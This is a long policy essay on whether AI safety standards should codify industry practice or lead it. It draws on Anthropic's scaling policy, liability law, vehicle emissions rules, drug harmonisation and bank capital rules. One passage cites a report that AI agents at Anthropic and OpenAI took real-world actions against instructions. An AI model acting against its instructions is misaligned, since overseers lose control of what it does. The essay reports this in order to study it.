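Their case study on fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, shows how technology can overtake a standard. Older methods for reducing bias suited systems that sort people or things into categories. If a program accepts or rejects job applicants, an assessor can count how many it accepts from each group. A language model produces text on any subject for any purpose, so there may be nothing comparable to count. Much of the existing work addressed the older kind of system. A technical specification on bias that ISO and IEC published in 2024, two years after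 ChatGPT appeared, did not focus on language models.

Roberts and Ziosi preferred to divide the work, with formal bodies such as ISO standardising processes and management while faster organisations supply the technical detail. They also considered letting new organisations replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, or speeding the formal bodies up. Under the divided approach, an ISO standard might require a developer to evaluate its models by a set procedure, while MLCommons, an engineering consortium, supplied the benchmarks. MLCommons could then replace an outdated benchmark without reopening the standard. The arrangement depends on cooperation, and Roberts and Ziosi found that the formal bodies' links with the government institutes seemed weak.

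Even the International Telecommunication Union, itself a formal standards body, accepts this criticism. Its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* states that traditional procedures cannot keep pace with AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The report relies on Roberts and Ziosi's figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

Fairness may also be an unusual case, and Roberts and Ziosi did not present it as representative. One interviewee said that the American "four-fifths rule" treats a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below 80 percent of the most favoured group's rate, and that a system following this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Countries are less likely to disagree about whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent, so agreement on severe risks might come sooner. It might equally come later, because fairness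 is a relatively mature field and testing models for dangerous abilities is not.

Even if their findings hold generally, slowness also hurts standards that codify practice, since practice can change while a committee is writing it down. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that ISO and similar bodies should stick to codifying. A legislature or a government institute might set a requirement ahead of practice in a few months, and Roberts and Ziosi want faster institutions to handle the new problems that formal bodies cannot.

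### Does the evidence from computing carry over to safety?

The networking and programming cases concern products that have to work together, so companies had their own reasons to build and test internet standards. Companies have less reason to do the same for AI safety standards, which mostly limit harm to others.

People also learn less from using a safety practice than from using a network protocol. When two computers follow incompatible protocols, the connection fails and their owners notice at once, but a developer that skips a useful safety test will probably notice nothing. Suppose a developer without a certain safeguard has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident each year, and the safeguard cuts this to 1 percent. If five developers operate for three years, the chance that none of them has an accident is about 74 percent without the safeguard and about 86 percent with it.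 The most likely outcome is no accidents either way, so three years of use by the whole industry would reveal very little about a safeguard that halves the risk.

This is a serious problem for Premise 1, and I see no way to defend the premise in its original form for rare disasters. The best reply is that researchers can learn from trials instead of waiting for accidents. For example, they can hide a known fault in a model to see whether a test finds it. They could also borrow the IETF's rule and ask two independent teams to run the same procedure on the same model. If the teams got very different results, the procedure would not be ready to become a standard. But neither trial requires a developer to have already adopted the practice. We can therefore still demand evidence before setting a standard, but we can no longer claim that the evidence must come from existing practice.

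Supporters of codifying can still fairly argue that existing practice is good evidence that a company can run a test on every release, with its own staff and deadlines. A trial with a hidden fault can show that the test detects something, but not that a company can run it routinely under those conditions.

### The ratchet effect

If good practice becomes compulsory, companies may avoid it or hide it. Economists call this the ratchet effect and first studied it in planned economies. A Soviet factory manager who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so he had a reason to hold back output. Workers paid by the piece have done the same. The sociologist Donald Roy worked in an American machine shop in the 1940s, and his *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) describes how his fellow workers held back output because they expected management to cut the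 rate if they earned too much.

Martin Weitzman worked out the size of the effect in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, a manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target. Each year the planner raises the target by a fraction *λ* of the amount by which the manager beat it. The manager discounts future income at a rate *r*. One more unit today earns *b* now but raises the later targets, so the true reward for it comes to

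*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*).

If the planner closes half the gap each year and the manager discounts at 10 percent, the reward for an extra unit is 0.1 / 0.6, or a sixth of *b*. The extra unit raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, and these increases cancel the other five-sixths of the bonus.

An AI developer might reason in the same way about outside testing. Suppose it earns credit for each day of testing beyond the required minimum, but regulators keep raising that minimum toward the best developer's practice. An extra day will then earn credit for only a short time, so the developer may not allow it, or may allow it quietly. Secrecy would especially damage a standard that codifies existing practice, because regulators cannot codify a practice they do not know about.

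How much this matters depends on where the regulator sets the floor. In the earlier example of five developers who allow 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 days, a floor set at the median stays at 10 even if the leader goes from 30 days to 60. The developer in the middle has more reason for caution, since going from 10 days to 15 would raise the floor for everyone to 15. If the floor follows the best practice in use, as it does under some state-of-the-art clauses, the leader raises the floor whenever it improves its own practice. The strictest codifying standards are therefore also the most likely to discourage the leader from improving.

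An AI company also differs from Weitzman's manager because its competitors must meet the same target. If 30 days becomes the rule, a leader that already allows 30 days loses only the freedom to cut back, while its competitors have to catch up. It may welcome that and even publicise its practice, hoping regulators will copy it. The direct evidence for the ratchet effect comes from factories, and it does not settle whether AI developers would have a stronger motive to hold back or to publicise what they do.

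Regulators can weaken the effect by promising not to raise the minimum standard for several years, so that a developer that exceeds it keeps the credit for longer, but the standard then falls further behind a fast-changing technology. They can also require developers to disclose their safety practices, which makes existing practices harder to hide but doesn't help when a developer has decided not to try a practice at all.

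## The argument for setting standards ahead of practice

People who want standards to lead practice object that a survey of what developers do can find only the safeguards that developers had some reason to adopt. They argue that competition keeps some worthwhile safeguards from ever becoming practice, and that an industry's customs are not a measure of how careful it ought to be. They add that a legal requirement can bring about technology that nobody sells yet, and that some harms are too large or too permanent to learn from afterwards.

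Those who favor setting standards ahead of practice conclude that a common standard should sometimes require more than any developer already does. This claim is modest, because someone who thinks standards should normally codify practice can accept it and disagree only about how often a standard should go further.

### Safeguards that competition keeps out

The earlier example of two factories on a lake left out the people who lived there. To include the public, suppose each of two AI developers can install a safeguard at a cost of *c*. Each safeguard is worth 2 to the developer that installs it, 2 to its rival and 6 to the public. The rival benefits because a serious accident at one company could turn customers and governments against both.

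A developer that installs the safeguard gains 2 − *c* from doing so, whatever its rival does. If a rule makes both developers install one, each gains 4 − *c*. The developers and the public together gain 10 − *c* from each safeguard.

| Cost of the safeguard | Developer's gain from installing its own | Developer's gain if both must install | Total gain per safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
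| 3 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | −5 | −3 | 3 |
| 11 | −9 | −7 | −1 |

If the safeguard costs less than 2, each developer adopts it without any rule. A developer that hasn't adopted it is probably careless or badly informed, and a standard that codifies existing practice will catch that developer.

Between 2 and 4, neither developer adopts the safeguard alone, but each gains from a rule that binds both. They might write such a rule themselves through an industry body. It would lead practice, because neither developer does what it requires.

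Between 4 and 10, the safeguard is still worth more than it costs, but the developers bear the cost and the public gets most of the benefit. Both developers lose from a joint rule and would vote against it in any organisation they control, so only an outsider such as a legislature would impose it. Gupta (2024) takes a similar view of industry rules in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, calling for enforceable standards in the long run.

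A regulator who looked only at practice would find no safeguard in use at a cost of 3, 7 or 11, and could not tell from this that a safeguard is worth requiring at 3 or 7 but not at 11.

The model leaves out the race between the developers. Suppose a developer that installs the safeguard alone also loses 1 to its rival, because its next AI system comes out later. Each will then adopt without a rule only if the cost is below 1, and the range of costs at which they need a joint rule grows from 2–4 to 1–4. But caution could attract staff and customers. If a developer that installs the safeguard alone gains 1 from its rival instead of losing 1, each will adopt without a rule at any cost below 3.

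Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes this second effect is strong and calls it a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few had done so, the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and care about.

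The model also assumes that everyone knows the numbers, but the developers know the cost better than any regulator and gain from exaggerating it. If the true cost is 5, both have a reason to claim it is 11. Nobody knows the benefit to the public with much confidence either, so a legislature that acts because it believes the cost is between 4 and 10 may find that the cost was above 10. The model also leaves out a third developer in another country, which the rule would not reach and which might overtake the other two.

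### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company deciding that it could not keep a safety commitment alone. Its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 the company published a third version without that promise.

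Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

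The new policy divides safeguards much as the model does. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It introduced these protections in May 2025, at a cost it called reasonable when announcing the new policy (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now lists more expensive measures, such as security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state, as recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

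An appendix adds conditional promises. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the catastrophic risks, it will match their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can. It will also delay them if it has a clear lead. Promises like these could give companies in the model's middle range the same result as a joint rule, if each could check what the others were doing. But Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions are met.

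The change had other causes besides competition. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and still no one could show that the risk was high. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. Some of the safeguards were also unachievable, however much a company spent. RAND, an American research organisation, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

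Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, rejects the comparison with a prisoners' dilemma. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. In the model, such a company puts little value on anyone's safeguards and gains nothing from a joint rule, even at a cost of 3. If Karnofsky is right, the industry would agree on a standard over a narrower range than the model implies, and governments would have to do more of the work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had made a related point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which supports such voluntary policies but not as a substitute for regulation.

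Critics disagreed about whether Anthropic's mistake was making the promise in 2023 or withdrawing it in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that withdrawing it openly was better than quietly breaking it later, but argues that people had relied on it and that breaking it will make coordination between companies and governments harder. The essay also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company.

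Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work on AI policy, were hostile to Anthropic's revised policy at first but became more favourable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they pointed out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that some of the 11 companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation.

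The case is incomplete evidence that careful companies lose ground when they pause, because Anthropic's promise to pause never came into force. It does show that Anthropic expected a long pause to put it behind its competitors, and that this expectation was enough for it to drop the commitment.

On 30 November 2026, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No law required this, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly since rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend.

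Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that six weeks is a fair amount of time in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. So at least one developer was able to accept a six-week delay for a safeguard.

In the same announcement, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait by itself. It may have chosen the shorter period partly because the idea was new, but the gap is about what we would expect if the premise is right. A regulator who codified the best current practice would require only 14 days, even though the leading developer was asking for a legal waiting period four to six times as long.

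### Custom is not a measure of care

American courts have long had to decide whether a company is careful enough if it does what its competitors do. In the leading case, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, in March 1928, each towing a barge of coal bound for New York. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and both barges sank.

The US government broadcast weather forecasts by radio from Arlington twice a day, and on 8 March they predicted strong easterly winds. Four other tugs on the same route, the *Mars*, *Waltham*, *Menominee* and *A.L. Walker*, took shelter behind the Delaware breakwater that evening, partly because of these forecasts, according to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios, but the sets belonged to crew members and didn't work. Both tugs carried on past the breakwater.

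The cargo owners sued the barge company, which sued the tugs' owner. The cargo owners argued that tugs without effective radios were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage. According to the Southern District of New York's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the owner replied that neither the weather nor the barometer had looked bad until the tugs were well beyond the breakwater. If no reasonable captain could have foreseen the storm without a radio, the case depended on whether the owner should have supplied one.

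The trial judge relied on custom in holding that the owner should have equipped its tugs with radios. A witness had testified that 90 percent of coastal tugs carried radios, and the judge concluded that the practice was almost universal.

The appeals court upheld the result in 1932 but rejected the reasoning. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand found no general custom of supplying radios, since only one company did so and the rest left it to their crews (Hand, 1932). But he wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and could have warned the captains in time. "Courts must in the end say what is required", he concluded, because some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if the whole industry does it.

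The facts of *T.J. Hooper* support a narrower claim than the opinion's language does. A rule requiring owners to supply radios would have been a codifying standard by the definitions used here, since one company already supplied them. The radio was also a tested product that many crews had bought for themselves. The case is therefore good authority for holding an industry to the practice of its most careful member, but weaker authority for requiring something that nobody has tried.

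Judges outside shipping have widely followed the T.J. Hooper ruling, including in cases about defective products, as the list of later citations in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* shows.

Medicine is the main exception. Courts generally judge a doctor by what other doctors do, on the grounds that judges and juries are poorly placed to second-guess a profession. The Supreme Court of Washington state departed from this rule in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, since only about one in 25,000 people that age had it. The court held two of them liable anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and the patient had lost much of her sight. The state legislature tried to restore the older rule the following year, and few other courts have followed the decision.

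AI resembles both kinds of case. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialist judgement, as medicine does, which is a reason to defer to the specialists. But frontier developers' customs come from a handful of competing companies that each save time by skipping a test, whereas doctors' customs come from a large profession whose members mostly don't profit from skipping one.

Liability can also change what developers do before any accident. If a developer in the earlier model expects courts to make it pay for half the harm to the public, its own benefit from the safeguard rises from 2 to 5, and it will adopt the safeguard alone at any cost below 5. But this works only if the victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer can afford to pay them. A large enough disaster could bankrupt even a company worth a trillion dollars, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the company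 no reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay.

### Requirements that call forth technology

*Technology forcing* means setting a legal requirement that no available product meets, so that industry has to develop one that does. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970.

Car exhaust was the main source of smog in Los Angeles, and carmakers had been slow to deal with it. In 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. State law required controls on new cars a year after the state had approved two suitable devices. Officials then approved four, all from independent suppliers, and the carmakers found that they could fit controls for the 1966 model year. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the companies of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. If the allegation was true, a standard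 based on industry practice in those years would have codified the results of that conspiracy.

Congress took the opposite approach when it required 90 percent cuts in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel emissions starting with the 1975 model year, and in nitrogen oxides starting with 1976. No production car was close to meeting these limits. Legislators chose them by estimating how clean the air had to be and working backwards, without first finding out what carmakers could achieve. Carmakers faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold that missed the limits, when many new cars cost less than half that. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production.

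The deadlines soon slipped. The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), William Ruckelshaus, postpone each of them by one year. He refused in 1972, and the carmakers went to court. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back, reasoning that an unnecessary one-year delay would add only a modest amount of pollution, while wrongly refusing one might shut down much of the industry. Ruckelshaus then granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California.

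To meet the interim limits, manufacturers fitted most American cars of the 1975 model year with catalytic converters, which turn much of the carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Because lead in petrol ruins converters, the EPA also required larger filling stations to sell unleaded fuel. Honda met the original 1975 limits with a new engine that needed no converter.

Congress postponed the limits again in 1974 and 1977, and the EPA did so in between. The full limit on unburned fuel took effect for 1980 models, five years late, and the one on carbon monoxide for 1981 models, six years late and with some waivers. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams a mile to 1.0, and American cars did not have to come close to the original figure until the 1990s. Technology forcing worked in that cars became far cleaner than any company had planned, but carmakers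 missed every original deadline and one of the three targets.

California's attempt to force carmakers to produce electric cars went worse. In September 1990 the state's Air Resources Board ordered the seven largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they offered for sale in California emission-free by 1998, rising to 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had shown an electric prototype that January, which encouraged the board to think the technology was nearly ready.

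By late 1995 a panel of experts had advised the board that suitable batteries would not be available in quantity by 1998. In March 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, in return for carmakers' promises to put a few thousand demonstration vehicles on the road. It later let hybrids and very clean petrol cars count towards the 10 percent. After the carmakers sued, the board rewrote the rule again in 2003 to let companies comply with a small number of fuel-cell cars. General Motors built about 1,100 of its own electric model, the EV1, then took the cars back from the drivers who had leased them and crushed most of them.

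The quota may still have done some good. The programme survived in weaker form, and Tesla later earned money by selling credits under it to other carmakers. Electric cars made up about a quarter of new sales in California by 2023. But the batteries that made this possible owed much to development for laptops and phones, and they came about two decades after the original deadline.

The clearest difference between the two cases is how close the technology was to being ready. Engineers had built catalytic converters for vehicles in the 1950s, and the remaining work was to make them durable and cheap and to remove lead from the fuel. The electric car needed a much better battery, and nobody knew how to make one at an acceptable price. The board misjudged this because it had seen a prototype, which showed that an electric car could run but not that a company could sell thousands of them.

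Both targets were easy to measure. Grams of pollutant per mile was a close measure of the harm itself, and companies could reduce it however they liked, as Honda did. The California quota counted only vehicles of a particular kind, so a better engine did not bring a company any closer to meeting it, and compliance depended on customers wanting to buy the cars.

The penalties also differed in how credible they were to companies. California could fine a carmaker $5,000 for each missing electric car, but the board had written the quota itself, reviewed it every two years and could change it by a vote, so carmakers had good reason to spend money arguing for a change. Congress had written its limits into the statute, and the EPA could move the deadline only once, by one year. Even so, nobody quite believed that the government would shut down the Detroit carmakers, whereas it could credibly threaten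 to enforce the interim limits of 1973.

Anthropic's own experience resembles both cases on a small scale. Its 2023 policy required strong protection against users who trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons, before anyone had shown how to provide it. Karnofsky credits the policy with much of the pressure that led researchers to develop a new kind of filter that checks both what users type and what the model answers. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters. But the policy's later stages, which people understood to require protection against state-backed attackers, had no comparable effect. Karnofsky found those goals daunting and abstract, and saw a choice between long shots at meeting them and small improvements that would fall short.

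Karnofsky concludes from this that a target drives progress best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. This is one insider's account of one company, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters deserved all the effort, but it agrees with the evidence from cars. A legislature that wanted to force better AI safeguards would do well to look for one that, like the catalytic converter, already works in a laboratory but that no company has yet had enough reason to finish.

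### Harms that come too late to teach anything

Most safety rules follow accidents. This is tolerable when accidents are frequent and each causes a small share of the total harm. Suppose a certain kind of accident would happen every year for 20 years, causing the same amount of harm each time. An industry that adopts the right safeguard after the first accident prevents the other 19. But if the same total harm comes from a single accident, adopting the safeguard afterward prevents none of it.

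Advanced AI could cause harms that cannot be undone. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves, the developer cannot get them back, and improving security afterward will not protect that model. A pathogen designed with a model's help could spread before anyone traced it.

If developers adopted safeguards only after conclusive trials, their safeguards would always be a generation of models behind. Anthropic, for example, supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

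The premise is weaker where smaller incidents give warning of large disasters. For instance, Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI took real-world actions against instructions in 2026, and that both companies paused some training. An industry that studies near misses can learn a good deal without a catastrophe, but a warning helps only if it arrives early enough and somebody turns it into a rule. A commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

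The premise also does not identify the right safeguard. The rarer and more unfamiliar a harm is, the less anybody knows about how to prevent it, so anyone who argues for acting early because the danger is unprecedented is also admitting that there is little experience to base the rule on.

### When there is no practice to look at

A rule-maker with no existing practice to study may require the wrong thing. This is the most serious objection to setting standards ahead of practice. Anthropic's 2023 policy was in effect such a standard, written by one company for itself, and it contains several examples of the problem.

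Anthropic's safety policy originally required a full round of safety testing at least every three months. The company later found that this led its teams to test often rather than well, and changed the interval to six months. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too quickly. Security staff put much of their effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the network. Karnofsky worries that ordinary security suffered as a result. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though Amodei described the number as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

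The policy may also have made the company's judgement worse. Anthropic would have had to pause if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were still below those thresholds, though he believed the company had not made unreasonable calls. A legislature would know less about the technology than Anthropic did, so it would presumably make more mistakes of this kind.

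One reply is that a standard can require a result and leave the method open, as Congress did with exhaust gases. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry now take roughly this form. A developer would have to make a strong argument that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but could choose its own tests and safeguards. This avoids prescribing a method that turns out to be useless. Compliance would be harder to judge than it is for exhaust gases, which an inspector can measure in grams per mile, because experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Amodei has since proposed giving regulators the power to block training or release when they find the risk unacceptable. The quality of such a standard would depend heavily on who applied it.

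A rule-maker can also create some evidence before imposing a rule. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is one such trial. If it runs for a year, Congress could learn how much research it delayed and whether the company discovered anything while waiting that changed its plans. Congress could not learn how disruptive a 60-day wait would be, since the later weeks might disrupt research more than the earlier ones, but it would have some evidence on which to base an estimate.

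Another reason to start from current practice is political. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a lot about whether a safeguard would slow the industry down, and that it is much easier to pass a law requiring what developers already do. This observation describes 2026 and does not show that such laws are sufficient, and legislators who act on it risk the ratchet effect. A standard set ahead of practice avoids this because its floor is based on an estimate of the risk and does not rise when a developer improves.

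Rule-makers who expect to make mistakes will want to correct them quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July 2026, which no legislature could do with a statute. But the same flexibility makes a rule easy to weaken, as California's carmakers discovered. The Clean Air Act dealt with this by dividing up the decisions. Congress fixed the size of the cuts, the EPA could allow one extra year and set interim limits, and the companies chose the technology. An AI statute could similarly fix what developers must demonstrate and by when, and let an agency choose the tests and replace them as soon as better ones exist.

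## How other industries agreed common standards: medicines, banking and nuclear power

In the cases from computing and cars, a single committee or government usually set the rule. A common standard for AI would need agreement among rival companies, and perhaps among governments that already have different rules. Drug regulators, bank supervisors and nuclear power companies have all reached such agreements, mostly by building on existing rules or practices. Drug regulators merged their national rules, bank supervisors came to rely on the banks' own methods, and nuclear companies copied their best-run plants.

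### Medicines: merging national rules

In the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan and the United States had to satisfy three regulators. All three required evidence that the drug was safe, effective and well made, but they asked for different studies, so companies often repeated animal tests and clinical trials. In 1990 the regulators and the main industry associations of the three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH (2021) lists preventing unnecessary duplication of trials among its purposes.

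Companies help write new guidelines, but only regulators can adopt them. The formal procedure has five steps, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A working group of experts from regulators and industry writes a draft that all of them can accept. The members endorse it, each regulator invites public comments, and the regulators adopt a final text. Each regulator then puts the text into effect in its own jurisdiction. In the European Union, a committee of the European Medicines Agency does this, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*.

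ICH's best-known guideline, on good clinical practice, dates from 1996. It covers how to run trials on people, including informed consent, review by an ethics committee and records that an inspector can check. It drew on codes already in force in the three regions and several other countries, so it largely codified existing rules. It still changed a good deal in places with looser rules. Japan's earlier code, for example, had accepted oral consent, but the guideline required written consent. After Japan made the guideline law in 1997, the number of trials there fell sharply, partly because hospitals lacked the staff to meet the new requirements.

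Wide use of ICH's clinical trial guideline did not show that everything in it was worth doing. In *The Lancet* in 2005, David Grimes and colleagues called it a "bronze standard" because it rested on informal consensus among its drafters rather than evidence. Companies were spending heavily on checking trial data against hospital records line by line, with little proof that this made the results more reliable. ICH encouraged more selective checking when it revised the guideline in 2016, 20 years after the original.

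### Does harmonisation settle on the lowest common level?

Critics of harmonisation expect the common rule to end up close to the weakest national one, because tightening lax rules imposes new costs on companies and relaxing strict ones does not. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed made the best-known case against ICH in the early 2000s. They studied its toxicity-testing guidelines and concluded that regulators and companies had used the promise of faster innovation to justify lower safety standards.

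One of the disputed guidelines covered long-term tests in animals other than rodents, usually dogs. American regulators had wanted these tests to last 12 months and European regulators had accepted six. In 1998 ICH settled on nine, although Europe continued to accept six.

The nine-month standard reduced testing for drugs sold in both markets, even though it was the midpoint of the two earlier rules. A company developing one drug for both markets had previously needed a 12-month study, because meeting Europe's shorter requirement was not enough. After harmonisation it could stop at nine months, a quarter less testing.

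The same thing happens whenever regulators set a common level below the strictest national rule. It matters less when the national rules require different studies rather than different amounts of the same study. A company then saves money by running one study instead of two, and patients lose little if either study would have revealed the problem.

ICH's defenders reply that the extra months rarely revealed anything important. They also say that animal tests are an imperfect guide to human risk, since rats develop some tumours through processes that do not occur in people. There are benefits to set against any loss of information, including timelier clinical trials and the use of fewer animals, which EMA's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* mentions.

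Abraham and Reed were right that some requirements fell, and patients' groups had no seat in the original organisation from which to object. It is much harder to establish whether anyone was harmed. If a drug slightly raised the risk of cancer, the extra cases might take decades to appear, and doctors would struggle to tell them from cancers that would have occurred anyway. For the same reason, ICH's defenders cannot prove that the changes were harmless.

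ICH dealt with a later proposal more carefully. Companies had long tested drugs for cancer risk by giving them to rats for two years, and in 2012 ICH began to consider when they could skip this study. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators tested the idea. Companies predicted from existing evidence what a rat study would find, and regulators compared the predictions with the results. The revised guideline, ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022), lets companies skip the rat study in some cases where other evidence is sufficient. The process took ten years, but it gave regulators a reason to relax the rule, which a compromise between 12 months and six could not have done.

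An AI developer that releases the same model worldwide is in much the same position as the drug company. If it already follows the strictest national rule everywhere, a common standard set at the midpoint of national rules would weaken its safety practices. But most countries have few AI rules to merge, and no regulator has decades of results from the tests that developers use. An AI version of ICH would have to write from scratch the kind of requirements that drug regulators had already tried out in their own countries.

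### Banking: adopting the banks' own models

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If a bank lends 100, with 92 from depositors and 8 from shareholders, it can lose 8 and still repay its depositors. Shareholders usually earn a higher return when a bank holds less capital, so a country with lax rules gives its banks an advantage over foreign competitors.

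In the early 1980s the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling just as Latin American countries were struggling to repay their loans, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the leading financial countries, agreed on a standard now called Basel I. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their *risk-weighted assets*. An ordinary business loan counted at 100 percent of its value, a home loan at 50 percent, and a loan to the government of a rich country at zero. A bank with $100 million of each therefore had $150 million of risk-weighted assets and needed $12 million of capital.

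Some countries, including Britain, already weighted assets by risk, so the method codified existing practice. The 8 percent figure came more from negotiation than from any calculation of how much a bank might lose, and it forced some banks to find more capital. Japanese banks could count some of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards it, a concession that looked unwise once the Tokyo stock market fell. The accord still worked as a common standard. By September 1993 all the members' large international banks met the minimum, and almost every country with such banks eventually adopted it.

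Basel I covered loans but not the risk that shares, bonds or currencies would change in price. The Committee proposed a method for this risk in 1993. Large banks already estimated it with computer models and objected that the Committee's method was cruder. In April 1995 the Committee accepted the models, a decision that the trade article *Landmark development* describes as a dramatic departure from the original plan. The final rules followed in 1996.

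The models produced a figure called *value at risk*, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The Committee required supervisors to approve each model and banks to hold capital of at least three times the model's ten-day figure. Banks also had to compare the model's daily figures with their actual results. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate model's figure two or three times a year. A bank whose losses exceeded it five times or more could expect to need extra capital, and ten times suggested that the model was faulty.

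Basel II extended this approach to loans in 2004. Basel I had required the same capital for loans to most companies, however risky, so banks could earn more on their capital by keeping the risky loans and selling the safe ones. Under the new rules, large banks could, with permission, make their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. The Committee's formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000.

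A supervisor can check a one-in-100-days loss figure against 250 daily results a year, but gets only one result a year for a one-in-1,000-years figure. Even a century of lending has about a 90 percent chance of including no year that bad. Defaults by individual borrowers provide some evidence sooner, but mostly from ordinary years, when borrowers do not all get into trouble at once.

The banks also had a new reason to underestimate their risks. A bank that uses a model to manage its own money wants an accurate estimate, but once the same model sets its capital requirement, a low estimate saves it money. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable when people have something to gain from it.

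During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, trading losses at several large banks exceeded their value-at-risk figures far more often than one day in 100. From 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had let the biggest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied self-regulation in other industries. Bear Stearns, one of the banks in the programme, had not properly allowed for a steep fall in house prices.

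The crisis was not a clean test of Basel II, though, because many countries had only just introduced it. Bad models were also only part of the problem. Shortly before its rescue, Bear Stearns still reported more capital than the rules required, but it ran out of cash.

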